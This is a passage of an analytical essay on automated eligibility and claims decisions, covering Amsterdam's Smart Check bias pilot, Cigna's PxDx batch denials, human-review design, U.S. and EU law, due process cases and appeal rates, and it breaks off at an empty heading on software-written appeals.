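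Amsterdam chose to equalize the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it is a value judgement, and an agency should make it before seeing which measure makes its model look best.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city's existing process had a different bias. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

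To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among cases that didn't, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and suspicion, and the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. But the city hadn't tried to correct for parenthood, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

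In mid-2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications for about three months. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased but were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city gave up on Smart Check in November 2023.

Investigations probably increased because more than half of the cases in the training data were labeled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the real population. If 7% is roughly the true rate, Elkan's correction formula turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with a real probability above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse also thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been an easy fix.

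The reversed bias is harder to explain. Conditions may have changed between the two tests, or chance may have played a part. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a rate 22% higher for women. The city would need about 3,200 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, which is a lot for one city in three months. A pilot should run until it has enough applicants to detect the gaps that would stop the launch.

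De Zwart, a critic of Smart Check, thought that no technical adjustment could remove the risk to welfare recipients' rights, according to an account reposted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The pilot doesn't settle this, since a better threshold and a longer test might have produced a useful model. It does show that a model can pass a fairness test on old applications and fail it on new ones a year or two later. The city's public register still lists fairer treatment and better selection as advantages of Smart Check, in an entry last changed in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended.

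Other European agencies have tested less. Rotterdam's scorecard used age, sex and marital status (Global Voices' *Undertones*, 2023), and the city told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. CNAF, the French family benefits agency, said it had never audited its model for bias. In Britain, an internal assessment released in late 2024 found that a model for checking requests for advance payments of Universal Credit treated people differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department defended the model by saying that a person always makes the final decision. That defence is incomplete because an innocent person who is flagged still has to go through the investigation.

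### Launching in stages

Even a fair and accurate system can drive people away, and only a comparison with places that don't yet use it will show how many. Starting in 2007, Indiana replaced much of its local casework for food aid, cash assistance and Medicaid with call centers, online forms and central document processing run by IBM. The state introduced the system region by region and stopped after 59 of its 92 counties. This allowed an unplanned comparison, by the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer, of counties with and without the system.

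A year after the change, enrollment had fallen by 15% in food aid, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid. Among new applicants, the new system mostly deterred less needy people, as defenders of paperwork would hope. But at renewal, it removed people who were needier than average. Medicaid enrollment stayed lower long after the state ended the IBM contract. People lost benefits because they had to deal with distant call centers and get every document to the right place on time, which could have happened without a predictive model.

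Indiana's counties joined in an order the state had chosen, so Wu and Meyer had to rule out other explanations for the decline. An agency planning such a comparison could choose at random which offices go first. It should write down beforehand what would make it stop, such as a 3% drop in recipients relative to the offices still waiting. In an office serving 20,000 households, a fall as large as the one in Indiana's food aid would leave 3,000 fewer households on the program. The agency should also keep enough caseworkers to switch an office back to the old process within days and reopen the cases of people who dropped out under the new one.

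## Having a person review each denial

Testing before launch can't catch every mistake the software will make on individual files, so lawmakers often require a person to check its work. The usual compromise lets software approve a claim on its own but requires a qualified person to decide any denial. Easy approvals go through at once, and experts spend their time on the decisions that can hurt a claimant. Because approvals don't need a person's review, the rule guards only against false denials.

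In the invented example of 1,000 claims, software with a 60% threshold approves 880 and flags 120 for denial, of which 45 are valid. Suppose an attentive reviewer approves 30 of the 45 valid claims and 6 of the 75 invalid ones, while a passive reviewer approves only two valid claims and one invalid one. The table also applies the same reversal rates to a 90% threshold.

| Threshold and reviewer | False denials | False approvals |
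|---|---|---|
| 60%, no reviewer | 45 | 25 |
| 60%, attentive reviewer | 15 | 31 |
| 60%, passive reviewer | 43 | 26 |
| 90%, attentive reviewer | 37 | 17 |
| 90%, passive reviewer | 105 | 11 |

Attentive review works better than lowering the threshold to 40%, which also left 15 false denials but allowed 50 false approvals. The reviewer can use evidence that the software missed, although the 30 people whose false denials she reverses still have to wait for her decision.

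The passive reviewer signs 117 of 120 denials, so she changes almost nothing. She does more damage if the deployer relies on her when setting the threshold. With attentive review, raising the threshold to 90% looks sensible because it produces fewer errors of both kinds than the software alone does at 60%. If the reviewer turns out to be passive, the same change more than doubles the number of false denials.

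A deployer may also have little reason to want attentive review. Suppose reviewing 120 files at $50 each costs $6,000, and six extra false approvals cost another $12,000. That $18,000 is well spent if each of the 30 false denials avoided is worth $8,000, but a deployer that values them at only $500 each loses $3,000.

### Cigna's PxDx process

The cost of review can also discourage an insurer from denying claims. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, since a nurse screened the claim before a doctor reviewed it. Paying a small claim was cheaper than denying it.

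Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, avoided this cost more than a decade ago. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", uses a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim's procedure doesn't match its diagnosis, the software flags it for denial. According to former employees, company doctors then signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. PxDx is a fixed-rule system, since matching codes against a list doesn't require AI.

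In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records showing that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases.

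A 2014 presentation shows how cheap review changed Cigna's decision to deny claims. Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to its PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. It would have lost money on these denials if each had still cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

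Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed the denial seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said PxDx doesn't stop anyone from getting care because it applies after treatment. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

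Both accounts could be partly true, since the same list can speed up approvals and denials. The records don't show how many claims PxDx approved or how many denials were wrong. Members who sued Cigna repeat the 1.2-second figure in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), but they cite ProPublica for it, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also say Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. If so, the signatures made an automated process look like the review Cigna had promised.

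### What Medicare, employer plans and California require

Medicare Advantage has the clearest federal rules. Under regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, insurers can't decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The AAMC, an association of medical schools and teaching hospitals, summarized the guidance as barring insurers from relying on a larger dataset instead of the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes. Insurers can use software to assist, but they remain responsible for following the coverage rules.

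A physician or other suitable professional must review a medical denial before the insurer issues it. FindLaw's text of *§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations* requires the reviewer to have a current, unrestricted license and to know Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS also proposed that the reviewer's expertise should fit the service being denied, according to rulemaking text reposted by Intellicure. A deployer should therefore check the current wording before assigning reviewers. CMS audits some insurers' denials, but it doesn't calculate how many are inappropriate.

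Other programs have vaguer rules. Medicaid managed care requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make the decision to deny, but the regulations don't mention AI. ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits, requires employer plans to give denials a "full and fair" review, and KFF notes that no federal guidance explains what this means for AI. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes coverage algorithms as subject to essentially no regulatory oversight. That is only slightly exaggerated, though the Labor Department did pursue a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity individually. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

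California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), one of the most detailed laws, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The law also covers reviews after treatment, and a process like PxDx, as the former employees described it, would be hard to reconcile with it.

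California's regulator can also inspect the software, must examine compliance in its periodic on-site surveys, and can fine a health plan for each failure. An insurer that denies a request must give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. It requires insurers to revise their tools periodically to "maximize accuracy and reliability", which gives little guidance on the trade-off, because two thresholds can be almost equally accurate and still produce very different numbers of false denials.

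### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

Four states passed laws in 2025 against using AI to deny care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's law requires a health care provider to review a claim or request independently before the insurer denies it. In Texas, the insurance commissioner can inspect an automated review system at any time.

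More states followed in 2026. The table combines details from RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

| State | Starts | Who must review a denial | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | A licensed physician or other health professional | Annual reports on AI-aided denials |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Written explanations that name the criteria used |
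| Minnesota | August 25, 2026 | A person, because AI alone may not deny | Disclosure of AI use to members and the state |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | A person, because AI alone may not deny | Annual certification of accuracy monitoring and safeguards against discrimination |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional | Reports to the state on AI use |
| Utah | January 1, 2027 | A reviewer using independent medical judgment | Public statistics on approvals and denials |

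Georgia will also require a licensed provider to review and approve each denial from January 1, 2027. Alabama, Colorado and Washington require the software to take into account the individual patient's medical information. Indiana and Illinois passed laws on *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. Connecticut instead used its power as a payer, announcing AI rules for its state employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

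A ban on using AI as the "sole" basis for a denial is weaker than a duty to consider the patient's history, because an employee might satisfy the ban with a single click. Few of the outside checks would expose this practice, and public denial statistics don't show whether anyone read the files. Maryland's new law may be more useful, since it requires insurers to report denials every quarter and lets the commissioner investigate large increases. However, it wouldn't catch an insurer whose reviewers had always accepted the AI's denials without checking them.

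Most of these laws also apply only to decisions about medical necessity. Insurers can still let software deny a claim because the plan excludes the service or the paperwork is wrong. An insurer might therefore avoid the duty to have a clinician review a medical necessity denial by relabeling it as a coding error. Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was "not medically necessary", but it has also described its technology as a way to verify coding, The Hospitalist reported.

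### Federal attempts to override state laws

Since December 2025, the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would replace "cumbersome" state laws but keep general consumer protection. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's general AI act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, says neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*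 makes the same argument about executive orders.

Colorado's act was the only law the Justice Department had challenged by July, according to Manatt Health. The department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, and a federal court halted enforcement in April. Colorado replaced the act in May, before any ruling on its merits. The new version largely exempts organizations covered by the health privacy law HIPAA, including health insurers. It doesn't remove the separate duty to have a professional review medical denials.

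A June draft bill in Congress would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The later FRONTIER Act would limit new state obligations on AI developers but keep rules for companies that deploy AI. A revision outlined in November would let stronger state laws stand. Rules on how insurers review denials would therefore probably survive, unless courts treated an insurer that builds its own model as a developer.

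As of late November 2026, none of these proposals had become law. ERISA already limits state protection much more, because it exempts self-funded employer plans from most state insurance law, and most workers with job-based coverage are in such plans.

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested for it among medical experts who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. They made their own estimate, then saw an AI's and could revise theirs. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cutoff only 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 (7% of all assessments with AI support).

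These experts mostly kept their own view, which is encouraging for designs where the reviewer judges first. The experiment can't show whether AI helps overall, because the balance of helpful and harmful switches depends on how often the AI was wrong. Time pressure left the rate of harmful switches at about 7% but made the resulting errors larger. An insurer could therefore give its reviewers less time, see no change in how often they agree with the software, and still get worse decisions.

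The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Many claims systems probably require a written explanation to disagree with the AI but only one click to agree.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, as they did in all four studies that found none. Many of the other studies used online workers who had little reason to be careful. Claims reviewers are experts, but if their employer rewards speed, they may behave more like the online workers.

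Reviewers may also be worst at catching the most serious mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies rely on. Worse, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt a flawed system, and lets them and their vendors blame the reviewer when it fails. Britain's benefits department made a version of this promise when it responded to evidence of bias by saying that a person always makes the final decision. With the passive reviewer at a 90% threshold, there could be 105 false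 denials instead of 45.

The best evidence against Green's first claim comes from child protection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a Pennsylvania county where a technical fault made a risk tool show some wrong scores. Call screeners, who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They could also use other information about the families.

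Evidence from benefits and insurance weakly supports the same conclusion. Michigan later reversed 85% of the fraud findings its software had made alone, but 44% of those an investigator had completed. The investigators may have had easier cases, and a 44% reversal rate is still terrible. In the WISeR pilot, Cohere Health's approval rate rose from 62% to 84% after physician review. If no new records arrived between the two stages, its physicians approved 58% of the requests that the first stage hadn't.

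So people can catch software errors, at least when they have independent information and the authority to act on it. This weakens the case for Green's general pessimism, but not for his practical proposal that an agency should have to produce evidence that its oversight works before adopting an algorithm. An insurer could meet the same standard.

### Designing and monitoring the review

The reviewer should ideally read the original records and enter a decision before seeing the software's recommendation. This doesn't work if the deployer sends her only proposed denials, because receiving a file then reveals the recommendation. Mixing in some approved claims fixes this and lets her find false approvals too. The deployer should record her first and final decisions. If she often switches to agree with the software, and a later panel finds that her first decision was usually right, the recommendations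 are making her decisions worse.

Reviewers also need enough time. Someone with 200 files to review in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. A regulator can check whether reviewers had enough time, without seeing any medical records, by multiplying the number of denials by a plausible reading time and comparing the result with the hours they worked. A minimum time enforced by the software is less reliable because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, so logs should also show which records the reviewer opened. Batch signatures on medical denials, or many decisions within seconds, are clear warning signs.

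Planted test cases measure attention more directly. The deployer adds files in which the software wrongly recommends denial, along with some correct denials so that a reviewer who reverses everything doesn't get a perfect score. If reviewers catch 65 of 100 wrongful denials, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 74%. For one reviewer who catches 13 of 20, the range is roughly 41% to 85%, far too wide to justify disciplining that reviewer. The deployer also has to make sure no real claimant receives a letter about a test case.

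The *override rate*, the share of proposed denials that reviewers reverse, is simple to track but easy to misread. A rate of 1% may be fine if 99% of the software's denials are correct. But if a random re-review finds that 13% of proposed denials are wrong, reviewers with a 1% override rate catch at most 1/13, or about 8%, of the wrong denials. A target for overrides wouldn't help, because reviewers could meet it by reversing denials at random.

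Reviewers who disagree with a denial need protection from their employer. They should not report to a manager who has a savings target, and their employer should not count overrides as lost productivity. Disagreeing should take no more work than agreeing, and a manager who restores a denial that a reviewer reversed should have to sign it and give a reason. Reviewers also need a safe way to report pressure to deny. Connecticut's new whistleblower protections cover people at frontier AI developers, which would not help a doctor at an insurer. If the reviewers who reverse the most denials get fewer files or leave, the override rate may be falling only because the deployer has sidelined or driven out the people who were paying attention.

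## Giving notice, reasons and an appeal people can use

When a reviewer misses a wrongful denial, the claimant has to find the mistake herself. To do that, she needs:

- notice of the decision, in a form she is likely to see
- the rule the deployer applied and the facts it relied on
- a list of any missing evidence
- a deadline she can meet
- a reviewer who had no part in the decision and can reverse it.

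A deployer can provide notice, reasons and an appeal on paper and still give a claimant little chance to contest a decision. Michigan's unemployment agency technically gave notice when it emailed people to check their online accounts. A 14-day appeal deadline leaves a claimant no time to write anything if the letter takes four days to arrive and her clinic takes ten to find the records. A better deadline would run from the day the letter arrives and allow enough time for the slowest tenth of clinics to find records.

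### Two letters about the same denial

Take the patient whose file contains her therapist's notes but lacks the therapy form, and suppose the insurer's rules do make the form mandatory. The insurer could send her this:

> We have reviewed your request for services and cannot approve it at this time because the documentation does not establish medical necessity under our clinical guidelines. You may have the right to appeal. Your plan documents have details.

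She can't tell from this what is missing, and the stated reason is misleading, because nobody found the injection unnecessary. She might spend weeks getting her doctor to write about her pain, which wouldn't help. A usable letter would look more like this:

> On June 1, we denied your doctor's request for one spinal injection for your back pain. We will not pay for it unless we change this decision. Section 4 of our injection policy requires six weeks of physical therapy, confirmed by your clinic on form T-2. Your file includes notes on eight therapy visits between January 6 and February 24, but not form T-2. Your request meets every other condition. You can ask your clinic to send us the form. We will then decide within three days, and you do not need to appeal. If you think we are wrong, you can appeal by phone, online or by post until November 28. A doctor who had no part in this decision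 will review your file and can reverse it. You can get a free copy of the file, and our helpline can put you in touch with an independent adviser. Software compared your file with our policy. One of our doctors read the file and made the decision.

The second letter also exposes an odd rule, because readers can see that the insurer has evidence of the therapy and is refusing to pay over a form. Some insurers may prefer vague letters for that reason, but they can no longer blame the cost of writing specific ones, since a language model can draft them cheaply. A deployer can test a letter by giving it to 50 people from outside the industry and asking what is missing, who should send it and by when. The letter needs more work if 20 of them can't answer.

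### Hearings before a benefit stops

For public benefits in the United States, much of this list comes from constitutional law. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents after officials stopped, or planned to stop, their welfare payments. The city sent each recipient a letter with its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review and could include a written statement. If that official agreed with the decision, payments stopped immediately. Recipients could get a full hearing only afterwards, and those who won received the payments they had missed.

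The Court accepted the city's notice but held that recipients must get a hearing before the payments stop. They must be able to speak to the decision-maker in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they have one. The decision-maker must be impartial and not have taken part in the original decision, and must give reasons and identify the evidence. The Court rejected a purely written process because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't get professional help. It also didn't trust caseworkers to present the recipients' side, since the caseworkers had usually gathered the evidence against them.

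New York argued that most people accept a termination without challenge, so stopping payments before offering a hearing saves money on benefits and means fewer hearings. The Court found that the recipients' need for uninterrupted payments outweighed these savings. Decades later, Michigan reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed and did not uphold 70% of them, which also weakens New York's argument.

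Justice Black objected in dissent that the state would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, and the majority conceded that the state probably couldn't get that money back. An agency that can't stop payments quickly may also become slower to start them.

In 1976, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* limited the reach of *Goldberg*. Social Security had decided, mainly from medical reports, that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and it stopped his benefits without a hearing. The Court said that the procedure a person is due depends on three factors:

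1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and how much any extra procedure would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

The Court ruled against Eldridge on all three factors. Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so it thought a wrongful cut would usually do less harm than in *Goldberg*. It accepted, though, that getting a decision after a hearing took more than a year. The medical evidence was mostly in writing already, and a recipient's representative could see the whole file and respond before the cut. The Court also expected most people to ask for a hearing if their payments continued until then.

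The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, mentions reversal rates from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed to a hearing. Insurers' overturn rates also depend on whether they are calculated from all decisions or only those appealed. The Court treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal.

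### Applying the Mathews test to an automated cut

Suppose software proposes to stop a $600-a-month benefit for 1,000 people, and anyone who asks for a hearing keeps getting paid until the hearing is over. Suppose also that 60% of the people still entitled to the benefit ask for a hearing, as do 30% of the others. The table shows how much the agency pays to people who turn out not to be entitled for each entitled person it protects.

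| Share of proposed cuts that are wrong | Entitled people who keep their payments | Cost per person if hearings take three months | Cost per person if they take one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | $17,100 | $5,700 |
| 20% | 120 | $3,600 | $1,200 |
| 85% | 510 | $160 | $50 |

The hearings themselves cost extra, but the case for holding them before benefits stop is overwhelming if the software is usually wrong, and fairly weak if it is wrong 5% of the time and hearings are slow. An agency that has never measured its error rate can't credibly claim that more procedure would add little. Speed also matters a great deal, and in *Goldberg* the Court suggested that states could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly.

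Automation weakens some of the reasons Eldridge lost. His representative could read everything the agency relied on, but if an agency relies on a vendor's score it can't explain, the recipient doesn't know what to argue against. A doctor's report on a recipient is also much better evidence than an average of her annual income. Software also makes it cheap to send detailed notices and check payslips, so the government's burden is smaller than in 1976.

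Hearings are a poor remedy for a faulty formula, though, because each one corrects only one case. Under the second factor, a court could also ask whether the agency tested the formula before using it, since testing it on a few hundred files might prevent more errors than holding thousands of hearings.

Constitutional due process binds governments, so it mostly doesn't apply to private insurers. Their duties come from contracts, insurance law and the rules of programs such as Medicare Advantage. A public agency must still meet due process requirements when it hires a private vendor to run its software.

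### European rights against automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private insurers as well as public agencies. Article 22 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

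This ban would be easy to avoid if any human involvement were enough. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan, and banks then decide whether to lend. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held that the score is itself an automated decision if it plays a determining role in what the bank does. In the case before it, a low score led to refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, borrowers could have received no explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have made no "decision" it had to explain and the bank generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

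The same reasoning should apply to a vendor that scores claims for an insurer. In the earlier example, a passive reviewer signed 117 of the 120 denials the software proposed, so the insurer could hardly argue that the software played only a minor role. *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, called the ruling groundbreaking for AI-based decisions in general. But the court didn't say how often staff must depart from a score before the score no longer counts as the decision.

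Article 22 may change. The European Commission's proposed reform would no longer treat it as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped this change. Member states agreed on their position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current text applies for now.

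### What counts as an explanation

CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes the case of an Austrian customer whose mobile operator refused her a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

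The CJEU ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, so that they can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the outcome.

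This last kind of explanation is probably the most useful to claimants, because it can show them what to do next. "We would have approved this request with form T-2" is better than a list of 40 weighted factors. But many different changes could reverse the same decision, and a deployer might mention only the harmless ones. If the software would also have approved the request for a younger patient, the claimant should know that too. With a language model, the deployer should check such statements by making the change and rerunning the file.

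Companies often refuse to explain their models because of trade secrets. The court held that they must hand the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see. A national law that always puts trade secrets first is invalid. This compromise is sensible, but a claimant may have to litigate for years to benefit from it.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

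Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even if a person made the final decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain *high-risk* systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already give her that right.

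The Act's list of high-risk systems covers those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't clearly cover the software a private insurer uses to decide claims, so the Act may give a patient a right to an explanation of her premium but not of a denied claim, for which she may have to rely on the GDPR.

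Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. Deployers must monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also tell people when the system is used to make or assist decisions about them. Public bodies, and insurers that use listed systems for pricing and risk assessment, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

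These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment published in July moved the date for benefits and insurance to December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Some systems already on the market also get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so claimants probably can't rely on Article 86 before then.

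### Why so few people appeal

For a small claim, it can be rational not to appeal. If a patient has a 50% chance of recovering $350 for a blood test, an appeal is worth $175 to her on average, which may not justify a day of phone calls and paperwork. But small stakes can't explain why patients appeal so few skilled nursing denials, when a stay costs thousands of dollars and nearly all appeals succeed. Serious illness, short deadlines and not knowing about the right to appeal seem more likely reasons.

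Another explanation, from *Goldberg*, is that a person who has just lost her income has to spend her time finding money for food and rent, which leaves less for fighting the agency. The Court quoted a 1966 law review article which said that appealing takes "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" that few people on welfare have. That generalization is more than half a century old, but the problem it describes hasn't gone away. Many of the people whom a wrongful denial hurts most probably don't appeal, including those who are very ill, can't read the letter, or have no relative or doctor with time to help.

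### Winning an appeal and having to do it again

In Medicare Advantage, an insurer can approve a nursing home stay and later send a notice that it will stop paying. The patient can file a fast appeal with an independent reviewer, but even if she wins, the insurer can send another notice within days. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, written by Lipschutz for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a group that helps patients appeal, describes one such case.

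Mrs. S, who is 82 and has multiple sclerosis, broke her leg in a fall from her wheelchair. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks in a nursing home, but the first notice came after seven days. She appealed six times in about six weeks, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on the appeals, and developed serious pressure wounds during that time. After the last denial, she gave up and left the nursing home. Her wounds got worse, and surgeons amputated her leg. Nobody can be sure that a longer stay would have saved it, but an appeal process that takes 20 hours a week isn't a realistic safeguard for a patient in her condition.

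Her case is extreme but not unique. Acentra Health, which reviews these appeals in 29 states, found that 27% of Medicare Advantage termination notices were repeats within the same stay. One patient received 12 notices after winning earlier appeals. In repeat appeals, Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the insurer 77% of the time. They also judged that 92% of patients still needed skilled care when the notice arrived. Acentra sees only appealed cases, so the share of all terminations that are wrong is probably lower than these figures suggest.

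A patient who has to appeal repeatedly can lose her coverage even if the reviewer usually sides with her. If she had a 77% chance of winning each appeal, and the results were independent, her chance of winning six in a row would be 21%. If there were also a 10% chance each time that she was too tired or ill to appeal, it would fall to 11%. These figures are too pessimistic, because someone who has won once is more likely to win again. But even with a 95% chance of winning each appeal, she would have about a one in four chance of losing her coverage at some point over the six appeals.

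Since January 2025, CMS has told insurers that when they terminate coverage again after a patient wins an appeal, they must describe what has changed in her condition since then. Lipschutz thinks insurers aren't paying enough attention to this guidance and wants CMS to make it a binding rule with escalating penalties. His organization has also proposed making insurers wait at least 14 days after losing an appeal before they send another notice. In an eight-week stay with a first notice on day 7, weekly notices would force a patient to appeal seven times, and a 14-day wait would cut that to four. The wait would sometimes make the insurer pay for a few days of care that a patient no longer needed, so an exception for a well-documented recovery seems reasonable.

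### Appeals that don't depend on the claimant

Continued payment protects people during an appeal, but it helps less if those who lose have to pay the money back. Someone who is fairly sure of her case might still not appeal if losing would leave her with an $1,800 debt. Continued payment also does nothing for people who never appeal. A deployer can reach them by helping them file appeals or by reviewing denials without waiting for a request.

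Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials and 130 are wrong, about the rate the inspector general estimated for 2019. Independent reviews cost $300 each and correct 80% of the wrongful denials they cover. Without help, 20% of wrongly denied claimants and 10% of correctly denied claimants appeal. Calling every denied claimant, at $20 per call, raises these shares to 50% and 15%.

| Design | Reviews | Total cost | Wrongful denials corrected | Cost per correction |
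|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal on request | 113 | $33,900 | 21 | $1,600 |
| Appeal on request, with a call offering help | 196 | $78,800 | 52 | $1,500 |
| Automatic review of the half of denials nearest the threshold, which includes 80% of the wrongful ones | 500 | $150,000 | 83 | $1,800 |
| Automatic review of all denials | 1,000 | $300,000 | 104 | $2,900 |

Help with filing is the cheapest option per correction in the table, but it leaves 78 wrongful denials in place. Extending automatic review from half of the denials to all of them costs about $7,200 for each extra correction, which is barely worthwhile if a false denial does $8,000 of harm. Automatic review of borderline and high-stakes denials, with filing help for everyone else, therefore looks like a good starting point. The table leaves out invalid claims that reviewers approve by mistake.

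Medicare Advantage's automatic independent review begins only after a patient has appealed to the insurer and lost. Starting it at the first denial would protect far more people. The reviewer should be both new to the case and independent of the insurer, since a second doctor at the same company may repeat the first decision, as happened with van Terheyden's blood test.

### When software writes the appeals

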